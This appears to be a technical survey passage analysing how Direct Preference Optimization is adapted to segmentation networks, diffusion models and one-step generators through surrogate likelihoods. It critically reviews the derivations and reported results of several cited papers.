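Developers replace the missing log-probability with a computable quantity called a surrogate likelihood. For numbers, the natural choice is a Gaussian centered on the output. For masks, it is an independent Bernoulli distribution for each pixel. Both surrogates make the loss computable but restrict which rewards the model can express. Generators that turn random noise into samples have a different problem, since their distribution exists but its probabilities are hard to compute.

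### Treating the output as the mean of a Gaussian

Let $f$ be the network's output for some input and $f_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. Suppose that answers scatter around $f$ in a bell curve with a fixed variance $s^2$. The log-probability of an answer $y$ is then $-(y-f)^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant, which is also the assumption that makes squared-error training a form of maximum likelihood. Inserting it into the log-ratio margin gives

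$$h = \frac{-(y_w-f)^2 + (y_w-f_{\text{ref}})^2 + (y_l-f)^2 - (y_l-f_{\text{ref}})^2}{2s^2}$$

Every squared term occurs once with each sign and cancels. The cross terms leave

$$\beta h = \frac{\beta}{s^2}\,(f - f_{\text{ref}})\,(y_w - y_l)$$

If the output is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, the product becomes a dot product. The implicit reward of a single answer is

$$\frac{\beta}{s^2}\,(f - f_{\text{ref}})\left(y - \frac{f + f_{\text{ref}}}{2}\right)$$

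The fitted reward is linear in $y$, so it has no peak. If a rater prefers an age estimate of 30 to one of 20, the reward is even higher for 40. The loss depends only on the difference $y_w - y_l$, so the pairs (1, −1) and (101, 99) have the same effect on training.

The output can therefore overshoot the preferred answer. Take $f_{\text{ref}} = 0$, $y_w = 1$, $y_l = -1$ and $\beta/s^2 = 0.1$, so that $\beta h = 0.2 f$. If 75% of raters prefer $y_w$, the loss is lowest at $\beta h = \log 3$, which puts $f$ at about 5.5. Training has moved the output from 1 away from the preferred answer to 4.5 away. If every rater prefers $y_w$, the loss keeps falling as $f$ increases, so there is no finite optimum. Moving the two answers closer together makes the overshoot worse. With candidates at 0.1 and −0.1 and the same 75%, $f$ goes to about 55, because the reward is linear in the answer and its slope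 must be much steeper to produce the same difference in reward between closer answers.

If the raters' true reward were a straight line, RLHF would also move the output to 5.5. The two methods give different results when the reward has a peak. Suppose the reward is $-0.275\,(y-1)^2$, which is highest at 1 and also produces a 75% preference for this pair. RLHF with the same Gaussian policy balances the reward against the KL penalty and moves the output to 0.85, while DPO still moves it to 5.5. This is an example of the misspecified policy class from the last section, in which the policy has only one adjustable number.

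More data doesn't help here. If we add a second, equally common pair in which 75% of raters prefer 1 to 3, the two pairs push the output in opposite directions, and the loss is lowest at $f = 0$. The output doesn't move, even though the raters prefer 1 to the values on either side of it.

Making the variance trainable helps because $y^2$ then no longer cancels, so the implicit reward can have a peak. In the example with both pairs, DPO would find a mean of 0.85 and a variance 6.5 times smaller than the reference model's, which is the RLHF optimum. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes DPO for a Gaussian policy whose mean and standard deviation are both parameters. A network trained only to output a number has no standard deviation, so someone has to choose $s$. Since only $\beta/s^2$ enters the loss, choosing $s$ amounts to choosing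 the strength of the KL penalty.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *POPEN*, with a vision-language model that marks objects in response to instructions. Their model outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that a decoder turns into a mask. They consider the embedding's likelihood infeasible to calculate, so they replace the log-probability with cosine similarity. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity equals one minus half the squared distance, so this is the same Gaussian surrogate, applied only to the vectors' directions.

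An embedding can't diverge to infinity in this version, but it can still overshoot the best embedding. If the best and worst embeddings are 20 degrees apart, the direction that maximizes the margin is 80 degrees away from the best one. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by setting the loss to zero once the trained model's mask is better than the best candidate's. This stopping rule requires scoring masks during training.

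### Treating each pixel as a coin flip

A segmentation network computes a logit $z_i$ for each pixel, which the logistic function turns into a probability $p_i$ that the pixel belongs to the object. The user sees only a mask of the pixels with $p_i$ above one half. To get the log-probability of a whole mask, developers treat the pixels as independent and add $\log p_i$ over the pixels that the mask marks as object and $\log(1-p_i)$ over the rest.

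Where two masks agree, they contribute the same term to both log-probabilities, and it cancels. Where they differ, what remains is $\log p_i - \log(1-p_i)$, which is the logit. So

$$h = \sum_{i \in R} d_i\,(z_i - z_{\text{ref},i})$$

where $R$ is the set of pixels on which the masks differ, and $d_i$ is $+1$ if the preferred mask marks pixel $i$ as object and $-1$ if the rejected mask does. Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, point out the cancellation, and Peng, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *TopoDPO*, derive the logit form pixel by pixel.

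An error that both masks share produces no gradient. If the network misses half of a tumor and both candidate masks omit the same half, the pair contains no information about that half. The logits there may still drift, because all pixels share the network's weights, but the loss does not control the direction.

The implicit reward is also additive, since each pixel contributes a fixed amount whatever the other pixels are. The usual measures of mask quality are not additive. The Dice score is twice the area of overlap between two masks divided by the sum of their areas, and intersection over union (IoU) is the area of overlap divided by the area of their union. Suppose the true object has 10 pixels. If a mask contains only 2 of them, adding a third correct pixel raises the Dice score even if 4 false pixels come with it. If a mask contains only 9 of them, adding the tenth raises the score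 only if at most one false pixel comes with it. An additive reward makes the same trade-off between given correct and false pixels whatever else the mask contains, so it cannot reproduce the order in which Dice ranks masks. It can still give the true mask the highest reward, which limits the harm when the candidates are close to the truth.

### Summing or averaging over pixels

A 384×384 image has 147,456 pixels. Suppose two masks differ on a tenth of them, 75% of raters prefer one mask, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If $h$ is the sum over pixels, as the derivation requires, the loss reaches its minimum when each differing logit has moved by 0.00075 on average. Such a small change pushes hardly any pixel across the threshold of one half, so the user sees practically the same mask as before, even though the policy now predicts the raters' preference perfectly.

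Most of this work uses the average over all pixels instead. This has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 147,456, which gives about 0.0000007 and creates the opposite problem. The table compares these two choices with a third, proposed by Kalisch and colleagues, which averages only over the pixels where the masks differ.

| Scaling of the log-probability | Gradient weight after each differing logit has moved by 5 | Movement needed to fit a 75% preference |
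|---|---|---|
| Sum over pixels | 0 (to thousands of decimal places) | 0.00075 |
| Average over the image | 0.49 | 110 |
| Average over differing pixels | 0.38 | 11 |

A movement of 5 is large, as it takes a pixel from a probability of 0.08 to 0.92. Even then, averaging over the image keeps the weight close to its starting value of one half. The loss is nearly the straight line $\log 2 - \beta h/2$, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the policy learns the preference. The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, so it has almost no influence when the weight is nearly constant. DPO then keeps raising some logits and lowering others, and nothing in the loss stops it.

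Averaging over the image also makes a pair's total influence proportional to the area where its masks differ. Kalisch and colleagues warn that one mislabeled pair with a large difference can therefore outweigh many correct ones. Their normalization removes the dependence on area and restores some of the taper. It performed better than standard DPO on two medical datasets.

Peng and colleagues apply the logistic loss to each pixel separately and then average the results. Pixels that have moved far enough get less weight, while those that lag behind keep theirs. In effect, each differing pixel becomes a preference pair, with a label taken from the comparison of the whole masks. These labels are all correct if the preferred mask is the true one, but some are wrong if it is only the better of two predictions.

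### Making candidates by threshold or dropout

A preference pair needs two different answers, but a deterministic model gives only one for each input. Something has to be varied to produce a pair, and because of the cancellation, the choice of what to vary determines which pixels can get a gradient.

Konwer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization*, varied the threshold. They adapted SAM, a general-purpose segmentation network, to medical images and first trained it on the 10% of images with annotations. For further images, they thresholded the network's probability map at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to get four masks per image, then ranked these by IoU with the annotators' mask (the ground truth).

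The four masks are nested because every pixel above 0.6 is also above 0.3, so under the coin-flip surrogate, only pixels with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6 can receive a gradient. If the network gives part of a tumor a probability of 0.1, that part is missing from all four masks. The ranking mostly trains the network to expand or shrink its outline where it was already unsure.

Their loss uses all four masks at once. With $\rho_k$ as the log of the policy-to-reference ratio for the mask in place $k$, it is

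$$-\log \sigma\big(\rho_1 + 0.5\,\rho_2 - 0.5\,\rho_3 - \rho_4\big)$$

The weights add up to zero, so $Z$ cancels as it does for a pair. But the logistic function of the weighted sum no longer comes from a probability model. The standard extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings instead gives a product of several terms, one for each successive choice. The fitted value therefore no longer represents the share of annotators who would produce this ranking.

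On chest X-rays, the network trained on 10% of the images reached a Dice score of 75.60. Training it on mask rankings for another 10% raised the score to 78.87, while training on full annotations for both portions reached 79.13. Rankings therefore produced 93% of the improvement that full annotations gave, compared with 66% on abdominal CT scans and 29% on breast ultrasound. Konwer and colleagues computed the rankings from annotations of the additional images, although they call those images unannotated, so the experiment simulates an annotator who ranks masks without error.

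*Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (Nam, Jang and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds produce candidates that are too similar. Its method, MAPO, uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units, so each run gives a somewhat different mask. The candidate with the highest Dice score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer, provided their scores differ by at least 0.3. During training, MAPO generates new pairs from the current network at regular intervals.

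They tested seven networks on five sets of two-dimensional images. The Dice score rose in 33 of the 35 combinations. It fell only for RollingUNet, from 83.32 to 82.97 on skin lesions and from 90.78 to 89.04 on polyps. The largest gains were on the polyp images, where TransAttUNet's score rose from 53.80 to 81.73. For three-dimensional scans, the score rose in 11 of 12 combinations.

Nam and colleagues compared three sources of candidates on one network, U-Net, using the same loss. On polyps, the network scored 65.1 without preference training, 74.1 with dropout, 68.4 with thresholds and 68.3 with noise added to the input. On skin lesions, the three sources were within 0.2 points of each other. Dropout did worse than two other sources in a test on a different type of network. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (Jang, Kim and Yoon,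 2026) reports an average IoU of 39.1 with dropout, 44.7 with flipped and rescaled copies of the image, and 45.9 with changes to the wording of the text prompt. On two of the paper's five groups of datasets, dropout left the network worse than before training.

### Do the gains come from DPO?

Konwer et al. and Nam et al. both use the ground truth to label their pairs. Anyone who has the true mask for an image can train on it directly, so the improvement may come from the extra information in the labels rather than the preference loss.

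As a partial check, Konwer and colleagues trained only on the best of the four candidates. This also uses the ground truth but makes no comparison. It raised the Dice score on X-rays from 75.60 to 77.09, a little under half of the gain from rankings. On ultrasound and CT, it achieved less than a tenth of the gain from rankings. The rejected masks therefore contribute something in their setup.

The case for MAPO is weaker. Nam and colleagues say that training with DPO alone is often unstable, so they add the ordinary supervised losses, computed against the true mask and given a weight of one half. DPO's gradient on a differing logit is about $0.05$ divided by the number of pixels, since $\beta$ is 0.1 and DPO's weighting factor stays near one half. If the cross-entropy loss is averaged over pixels, as is usual, its gradient on a wrongly classified pixel is at least $0.25$ divided by the same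 number. The DPO term is then at most a fifth as strong as the cross-entropy term on the pixels that need correcting, so it seems unlikely to raise a score from 54 to 82 by itself.

The gains on the polyp images could also come from restarting training. Nam and colleagues report that several networks had low starting scores because they trained unstably on these images. MAPO begins its second phase from the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which could rescue an unstable run even without preferences. The baselines trained for the same number of epochs, but the published comparisons don't include a run with the restart and without the DPO term.

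For U-Net on skin lesions, MAPO's gain also depends on tuning the required gap between the candidates' scores. MAPO scored 82.80 with the chosen gap of 0.3, against 81.68 for ordinary training. With gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, it scored between 80.45 and 81.26, below ordinary training.

Peng and colleagues ran the controls needed to answer the question. Their network marks objects in aerial photographs from a verbal description. In each of their 8,762 pairs, the preferred mask is the ground truth and the rejected one is the network's own faulty prediction. They compared DPO with supervised training on the same images. One supervised version corrects only the pixels where the two masks differ, and its average gradient on those pixels starts at the same size as DPO's. The test set contains 4,590 difficult objects. The last column gives the average error in the number of separate pieces in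 the mask.

| Training after the supervised baseline | IoU (%) | Error in number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.88 | 2.77 |
| More supervised training | 49.63 | 2.12 |
| Supervised, differing pixels only | 50.72 | 1.18 |
| DPO, average over differing pixels | 49.12 | 2.08 |
| DPO, average over the image | 50.91 | 1.34 |
| DPO, pixel by pixel | 51.24 | 0.90 |

Supervised correction of the differing pixels accounts for 85% of the best method's improvement on both measures. DPO with the average over the image is no better than this control, since it gains 0.19 points of IoU but gets the number of pieces wrong more often. The pixel-by-pixel version beats the control on both measures, but Peng and colleagues give confidence intervals only for its lead over the other DPO variants.

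They attribute the advantage over image-level DPO to cancellation. If most pixels have large positive margins, the shared weight falls towards zero, and the remaining wrong pixels get almost no push. This should be rare at their settings, because the margin is averaged over all pixels, including those on which the masks agree. If a twentieth of the pixels differ and each logit has moved by 10, the shared weight is still 0.49. A more likely explanation is that the pixel-by-pixel loss reduces the push on pixels that have already moved, while the image-level loss keeps pushing them.

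Kalisch and colleagues' normalization does worse here than standard DPO, although it did better in their own tests. They designed it to limit the damage from mislabeled pairs, but this dataset has no such pairs because every preferred mask is ground truth. Reducing the influence of pairs with large differences therefore mostly discards useful corrections. Peng and colleagues also caution that this baseline was not trained under fully the same conditions as their own method.

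Removing the supervised loss from the method lowered IoU from 51.24% to 48.93%. That is still a point above the baseline, so DPO can improve a segmentation network without the supervised loss, but most of the gain disappears.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Some segmentation networks take a prompt along with the image, such as a click on an object or the name of a class. Changing the prompt is a convenient way to get a second mask, but the two masks then belong to different inputs, so $Z$ no longer cancels.

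*SAMPO-Path* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for microscope images of tissue. Its method, SAMPO, generates several sets of clicks for the same cell nuclei, some more informative than others. The network returns several masks for each set, and SAMPO scores them all by IoU with the ground truth. $Z$ cancels in the loss term that compares the best and worst masks from the same clicks, but not in the term that compares masks from good clicks with masks from bad clicks.

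Jang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their networks label the pixels of an image with classes the user names in words, and the result depends on the phrasing, for example whether the prompt mentions that the object is small. They run 14 phrasings, find the region where the results vary most, and ask which of two masks is better there. In an appendix, they derive their loss, RLPO, and give the leftover term as $\Delta = \beta \log Z(c_w) - \beta \log Z(c_l)$ for a winning prompt $c_w$ and a losing prompt $c_l$.

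The leftover term affects training, although they argue that it contributes no gradient because it is independent of the trainable weights. Their argument would hold if the term were outside the logistic function. It is inside, so it changes the gradient's weight from $\sigma(-\beta h)$ to $\sigma(-\beta h - \Delta)$ and moves the point at which the loss is lowest.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and there are only two possible masks, a good one with reward $\log 3$ and a bad one with reward 0. The reference model produces the good mask half of the time under prompt A and a tenth of the time under prompt B, so $Z$ is 2 for A and 1.2 for B. Comparing the good mask from A with the bad mask from B gives a reward gap of 1.10, of which the leftover accounts for 0.51. The RLHF optimum therefore has $h = 0.59$, but the loss without the leftover is lowest at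 $h = 1.10$, which is nearly twice as large.

$Z$ measures how well the reference model does under a given prompt. Without it, the advantage of a good prompt is counted as an advantage of the mask, and the policy has to account for the difference. The error should be largest in SAMPO, which makes some prompts worse on purpose. In RLPO, which makes a single small update per image, the error mainly gives some pairs too much weight and others too little.

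Shared pixels don't cancel across prompts either, because the network computes different probabilities for each prompt. If both masks correctly mark a pixel as object, the loss raises its probability under the winning prompt and lowers it under the losing one. Wu and colleagues add a supervised loss on both masks, which counteracts this. They say the preference loss alone can produce degenerate masks. Jang and colleagues add a loss that pulls the losing prompt's result towards the winning mask, but only outside the region the rater compared.

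Despite the flaw in its derivation, RLPO provides some of the best evidence that preferences can replace masks, since its training loss never uses the true mask directly. With the largest network and 64 images per dataset, average IoU over 18 datasets rose from 35.3 to 45.9. Training on the full masks with the same schedule reached 46.7. Removing the preference loss lowered the average to 40.5, so the additional loss that copies the winning mask produces about half of the gain by itself.

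The preferences again came from the ground truth, but Jang and colleagues checked them against human judgments. Twenty participants judged 600 pairs and agreed with the automatic label 92% of the time, taking 9.4 seconds per pair. Agreement fell to 84% on the one-third of pairs with the smallest differences. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the labels at random, the network still gained about 8 points.

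### Choosing among candidate masks

*SARFA* (Ward and Imran, 2026) avoids the surrogate. Its network, a version of SAM, outputs 16 candidate masks for an image and a score for each. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the policy is a distribution over the 16 masks and DPO's log-ratios are exact. The preferred mask is the one whose region of the image is closest to the true region in texture, shape and brightness.

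This satisfies the first assumption of the derivation, but for the task of choosing a mask rather than drawing one. If all 16 masks miss part of a tumor, the policy can't choose one that includes that part. The DPO term can change the masks only indirectly, through weights that the scores and the masks share. Ward and Imran's final prediction doesn't use the scores, because it combines the masks with a separate set of learned weights. With such a short list, $Z$ is also a sum of only 16 terms and easy to compute, which removes the main reason for using DPO.

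On lung scans that four radiologists had annotated, SARFA's distribution of masks was closer to the radiologists' than that of P²SAM, the most similar earlier method, with a distance of 0.206 against 0.353. The best match between individual masks was nearly the same for both methods, with a Dice score of 0.774 for SARFA and 0.772 for P²SAM.

Ward and Imran call the DPO term essential because removing it raised the distance from 0.194 to 5.799 in a run with eight candidates. Their other results make this hard to accept. Keeping the term but applying it every 15 steps instead of every 10 raised the distance to 6.502, while removing DPO together with the texture-based ranking and the learned weights gave a distance of only 0.557. When training is this sensitive to small changes, attributing a difference to DPO requires several runs per setting, and they report one figure for each.

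## Generators whose likelihood cannot be computed

Image generators turn random noise into pictures. For a fixed prompt and fixed noise, many of them are as deterministic as a segmentation network. But each new picture starts from fresh noise, so the generator defines a distribution over pictures, and a KL penalty and a best policy can make sense. However, DPO's loss needs the probability density of a particular picture four times per preference pair, and that density is not available.

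Computing that density requires finding every noise input that produces the picture and measuring how much the network stretches space around each input. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colors, this involves the determinant of a matrix with 786,432 rows. For some generators, the density doesn't exist. If the noise consists of only 128 numbers, the possible pictures form a 128-dimensional surface with zero volume in the space of all pictures. Training can move this surface off the reference model's surface, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

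### Diffusion-DPO

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of strength $t$ to get $x_t$, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of $T$ steps (often a thousand), adding a little fresh noise each time. Each step samples from a Gaussian with a known density, so the probability of a whole path $x_T, \dots, x_0$ is a product of known densities. The probability of the picture is the integral over all paths that end in it, which nobody can compute.

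Wallace and colleagues (2023) therefore developed Diffusion-DPO, which applies DPO to the denoising paths that generate images rather than to the images themselves. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) set out the derivation, which has four steps.

1. The KL penalty applies to the distribution of paths. This is at least as strict as a penalty on pictures, because two models can produce the same pictures by different paths. A picture's implicit reward becomes $\beta$ times the average of $\log\,(p_\theta(x_{0:T})/p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}))$ over the policy's paths that end in it.
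2. Sampling those paths is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO takes the finished picture and adds noise to it instead. This replaces the model's own generation process by the forward noising process. It is an approximation, not a bound.
3. The log-ratio of a path is a sum over $T$ steps, or $T$ times the average step. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and training can use one random step per pair.
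4. For Gaussian steps, each log-ratio reduces to a difference of squared errors.

Writing $e_\theta$ for the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$ of the policy's noise prediction and $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, the result is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T \omega_t \big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

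where $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The loss falls when the policy's denoising, compared with the reference model's, improves more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. It also falls when denoising gets worse on both, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected picture.

### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher margin

An upper bound can fall while the quantity under it rises. Suppose the scaled margin is 3 at half of the steps and −1 at the other half. The path margin is the average, 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, while the per-step losses average 0.68. If training changes the margin to 0.5 at every step, the average per-step loss falls to 0.47, but the path margin halves and its loss rises from 0.31 to 0.47. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets the per-step loss as having a separate implicit reward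 at every noise level. This loss trains the model to favor the preferred picture at each level, although the derivation only requires the model to favor it on average.

The noising shortcut in step 2 causes a different error. Averaging path log-probabilities over the forward process gives the evidence lower bound (ELBO), up to a term that doesn't depend on the model. As *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) notes, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus a nonnegative KL gap. DPO's margin contains four log-likelihoods, two of them subtracted, so replacing each with its lower bound gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the margin.

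Using the ELBO in place of the likelihood does little harm for the preferred picture. Its ELBO rises when the picture becomes more likely or when the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood narrows, and *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* counts both as improvements. But the loss also lowers the ELBO of the rejected picture, and it can do this by widening the gap without making the picture less likely.

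*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) measured the surrogate margin's error where the exact margin was also available. The task was to estimate the fraction of 2,714 preference labels that had been reversed. Estimates from the surrogate margin were too high by 0.18 to 0.21 at all four reversal rates. When no labels were reversed, the surrogate gave 193 comparisons a probability above 95% of being reversed, while the exact margin gave none a probability above 50%. This surrogate used a single noise level per comparison, so part of the error may come from sampling noise rather than the gap.

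Some language models also generate text by diffusion, filling in masked words over several rounds, and they too need the ELBO as a substitute for the likelihood. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) argues that the ELBO is close enough to the likelihood for DPO and that errors partly cancel between the two answers. It also shows that random errors in the margin bias the loss and its gradient even if they average out to zero, because $\log\sigma$ is curved, and it proposes ways to reduce their variance. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which scales such models to 100 billion parameters, reports using DPO on 1.5 million pairs with one random sample per ELBO.

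### A collapse and its repair

In *SIPO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator CogVideoX-2B with Diffusion-DPO on 10,000 human-labeled pairs. The original model scored 80.91 on VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality. Its score rose to 81.16 after 500 training steps, then fell to 67.28 after 1,000.

To find the cause, they tracked the implicit rewards in a smaller image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rewards of preferred and rejected pictures both fell during training, much as the probabilities of both answers can fall in a language model. They traced the instability to the lowest noise levels, roughly the last 60 of 1,000 denoising steps. There, the ratio between the model's step density and that of the noising process dropped below 0.9, so the approximation in step 2 of the derivation was least accurate. Leaving these levels out widened the gap between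 the two rewards, but both still fell.

The first repair, DPO-C&M, multiplies the loss at each noise level by this ratio, clipped to a narrow range around one. The full method, SIPO, instead multiplies the margin inside the logistic function by the clipped inverse of the ratio.

| CogVideoX-2B | VBench after 500 steps | VBench after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 81.16 | 67.28 |
| DPO-C&M | 81.37 | 81.46 |
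| SIPO | 81.53 | 81.68 |

Both repairs prevent the collapse, and DPO-C&M accounts for nearly all of the difference. Its weighting follows from the diagnosis, since it gives the unreliable noise levels less influence. SIPO's inverse ratio makes the margin larger at those levels, so the diagnosis doesn't explain the extra 0.22 points. SIPO's derivation treats the ratio as a constant, although it depends on the policy. SIPO is best seen as a stabilizer that doesn't recover the missing likelihood. Its gain over the untrained model is less than one point, and Diffusion-DPO reaches a third of that gain if training stops at 500 steps.

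Importance weighting has limits when the preference pairs come from other generators. Yang, Yang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on stronger generators' pictures, which it can hardly reproduce. Diffusion-DPO lowered the model's score on a preference benchmark, and importance weighting prevented this decline but brought no clear improvement.

### Deterministic samplers and one-step generators

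Diffusion-DPO needs random steps, but many recent generators, such as the image model FLUX, follow an ordinary differential equation from noise to picture and add no noise along the way. Each step then has only one possible outcome, so the ratio of path probabilities fails as it does for a network with one fixed output. *D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) describes the sampler's output for given noise as a point mass and calls direct preference optimization ill-posed for this reason.

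One can still compute denoising errors for such a model, as Yang, Yang and colleagues did for FLUX. But the resulting bound applies to a version of the model that adds noise at each step, not the version people use. The two versions produce the same distribution only if the network's predictions are exactly right for the distribution it generates, and nothing in preference training preserves this.

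One-step generators also lack a denoising error. They map noise to a picture in a single pass, usually after distillation from a slower diffusion model. They produce no intermediate pictures, and the network may never have learned to denoise one. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) note in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* that these models lack the path probabilities, step-by-step scores and tractable likelihoods that standard alignment methods rely on.

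### FestDPO: estimating the density from samples

One-step generators are fast, however, and Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, make use of this. For each prompt, they generate $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and estimate the density at an answer $y$ by how many samples lie near it:

$$\hat\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{k_h(y - y_1) + \dots + k_h(y - y_N)}{N}$$

Here $k_h$ is a Gaussian of width $h$, the bandwidth, and the method is called kernel density estimation. FestDPO estimates the reference model's density the same way and inserts both estimates into the ordinary DPO loss. The gradient pulls generated samples toward the preferred answer and pushes them away from the rejected one, and the samples closest to each answer move most.

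Lee and colleagues prove that the FestDPO loss converges to the DPO loss as $N$ grows, provided that $h$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that $N h^d$ still goes to infinity, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. Both models must also have a continuous, strictly positive density at the two answers in almost every pair, and the individual losses must not have extreme tails (uniform integrability). They also prove that the minimizer of the FestDPO loss converges to that of the DPO loss if the loss converges uniformly over all parameter settings and DPO has a single minimizer that is clearly better than any distant setting.

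They tested FestDPO on a one-dimensional problem with a known solution. The reference distribution has two peaks, and a smooth reward favors the right one. They drew 100,000 pairs, labeled them by the Bradley-Terry model and trained four types of few-step generator. All four came close to the exact optimum, as the theory predicts when FestDPO's conditions hold. The KL divergence from the optimum was about 0.003 in each case, compared with 0.17 for the reference distribution, calculated from their published parameters, so training removed about 98% of the divergence.

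### Do the conditions hold for pictures and proteins?

The toy problem used 2,048 to 8,192 samples per estimate. For pictures, Lee and colleagues used 12, and for proteins 64.

Halving the bandwidth while keeping $N h^d$ constant takes twice as many samples in one dimension and about $3 \times 10^{38}$ times as many in 128, the dimension of the protein representation. No feasible number of samples comes close to the regime the proofs cover. Lee and colleagues respond with an experiment in which 8, 12 and 24 samples gave almost the same picture quality. This supports using few samples, but it is weak evidence that the densities are accurate, because an estimate from 24 samples in such a high-dimensional space is hardly better than one from 8.

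With a single sample, the estimate is exactly the fixed-variance Gaussian surrogate, whose implicit reward is linear and can push an output past the preferred answer. With a very wide bump, it approaches the same formula, with the average output replacing the single sample, so the loss only shifts the average. With a narrow bump and few samples, the nearest sample dominates the estimate. In all three cases the loss can still push pictures in a useful direction, but it no longer fits a density ratio.

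*Positive density.* The preference pairs for pictures come from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset made with several other generators, so the one-step model may have practically no chance of producing those pictures. The estimate doesn't reveal this, because a Gaussian bump is positive everywhere and always returns a finite number. If $h$ stays fixed and $N$ grows, FestDPO becomes exact DPO for a generator whose outputs have Gaussian noise of width $h$ added. That blurred distribution has a density even if the original doesn't, but its optimum is different. In the protein experiments, both answers of each pair came from the reference generator, so positive density is more plausible there.

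The result that there is a single minimizer cannot hold for a neural network's weights, because swapping two units changes the weights but not the outputs. It could hold for distributions instead, but only if the pairs determined the distribution completely, which a finite dataset cannot do.

*Feature space.* Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike, so Lee and colleagues run each picture through a pretrained encoder and estimate densities among the resulting features. The KL divergence between two distributions of pictures equals the divergence between their features plus the average divergence among pictures with the same features. FestDPO's loss accounts for only the first term, so the generator can drift without penalty in any respect that the encoder discards. This is partly an advantage for proteins, because the encoder discards a molecule's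 rotation, which doesn't affect its quality, but it could allow artifacts in pictures.

Three encoders gave similar results on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the untrained model had an aesthetic score of 6.03. The score rose to 6.07 after training with the default encoder but fell slightly, to 5.99, with the CLIP encoder.

### How FestDPO compares with PSO and DrPO

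Pairwise sample optimization (PSO), by Miao and colleagues (2025), still uses path probabilities. It applies to few-step generators and treats each step as a Gaussian, which makes the path density explicit. Lee and colleagues used it with existing image pairs. The paths that produced those images are unknown, so Lee and colleagues had to construct the paths by adding noise, as in Diffusion-DPO.

Jiang and colleagues' drifting preference optimization (DrPO) does not use likelihoods. For each prompt, it generates 24 pictures, ranks them with a reward model and forms 12 winner-loser pairs. In an encoder's feature space, each generated picture is attracted to the winners and repelled by the losers nearby. A further force, which replaces the KL penalty, pulls it toward samples from the frozen original generator. The network learns to move its output a small step along the combined force. DrPO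 uses the reward only for ranking, so the reward doesn't need a gradient.

Lee and colleagues compared all three on the one-step generators SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-DMD2, and two of them on a protein generator. The win rates below are the share of Pick-a-Pic prompts on which the trained model's image gets a higher PickScore than the untrained model's. The protein error is the distance, in ångströms, between a generated structure and the structure predicted for an amino-acid sequence designed to fold into it.

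| Measure | Untrained | PSO | DrPO | FestDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, SDXL-Turbo | – | 65.6% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Win rate, SDXL-DMD2 | – | 77.0% | 67.0% | 88.3% |
| Human rating, match to prompt (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.77 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| Human rating, aesthetics (1–5) | 3.15 | 3.29 | 3.16 | 3.86 |
| Proteins, share of β-strands | 0.153 | – | 0.218 | 0.295 |
| Proteins, structure error | 9.30 | – | 9.01 | 7.44 |

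The human ratings are the strongest evidence for FestDPO. Fifteen annotators rated pictures for 80 prompts without knowing which method had made them, and each gave FestDPO the highest average. The annotators were collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers, so a replication with outside raters would be useful. PickScore is less informative, since its developers trained it on the same kind of data as the preference pairs. With SDXL-Turbo, PSO had a slightly higher average PickScore than FestDPO on one of the three prompt sets (23.22 against 23.18).

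The comparison puts DrPO at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues designed it to rank fresh samples from the current model, but Lee and colleagues tested only the version for existing pairs, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a naive attempt. DrPO's forces fade with distance, and pictures from other generators may be too far away to exert any. FestDPO takes the logarithm of a sum of bumps, so it keeps pulling the nearest sample however far away it is.

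In the protein experiments, FestDPO nearly doubled the share of β-strands, the flat segments that this generator produces too rarely. The structure error fell but remained far above 2 ångströms, the usual limit for a design that could work. Diversity fell slightly in both experiments.

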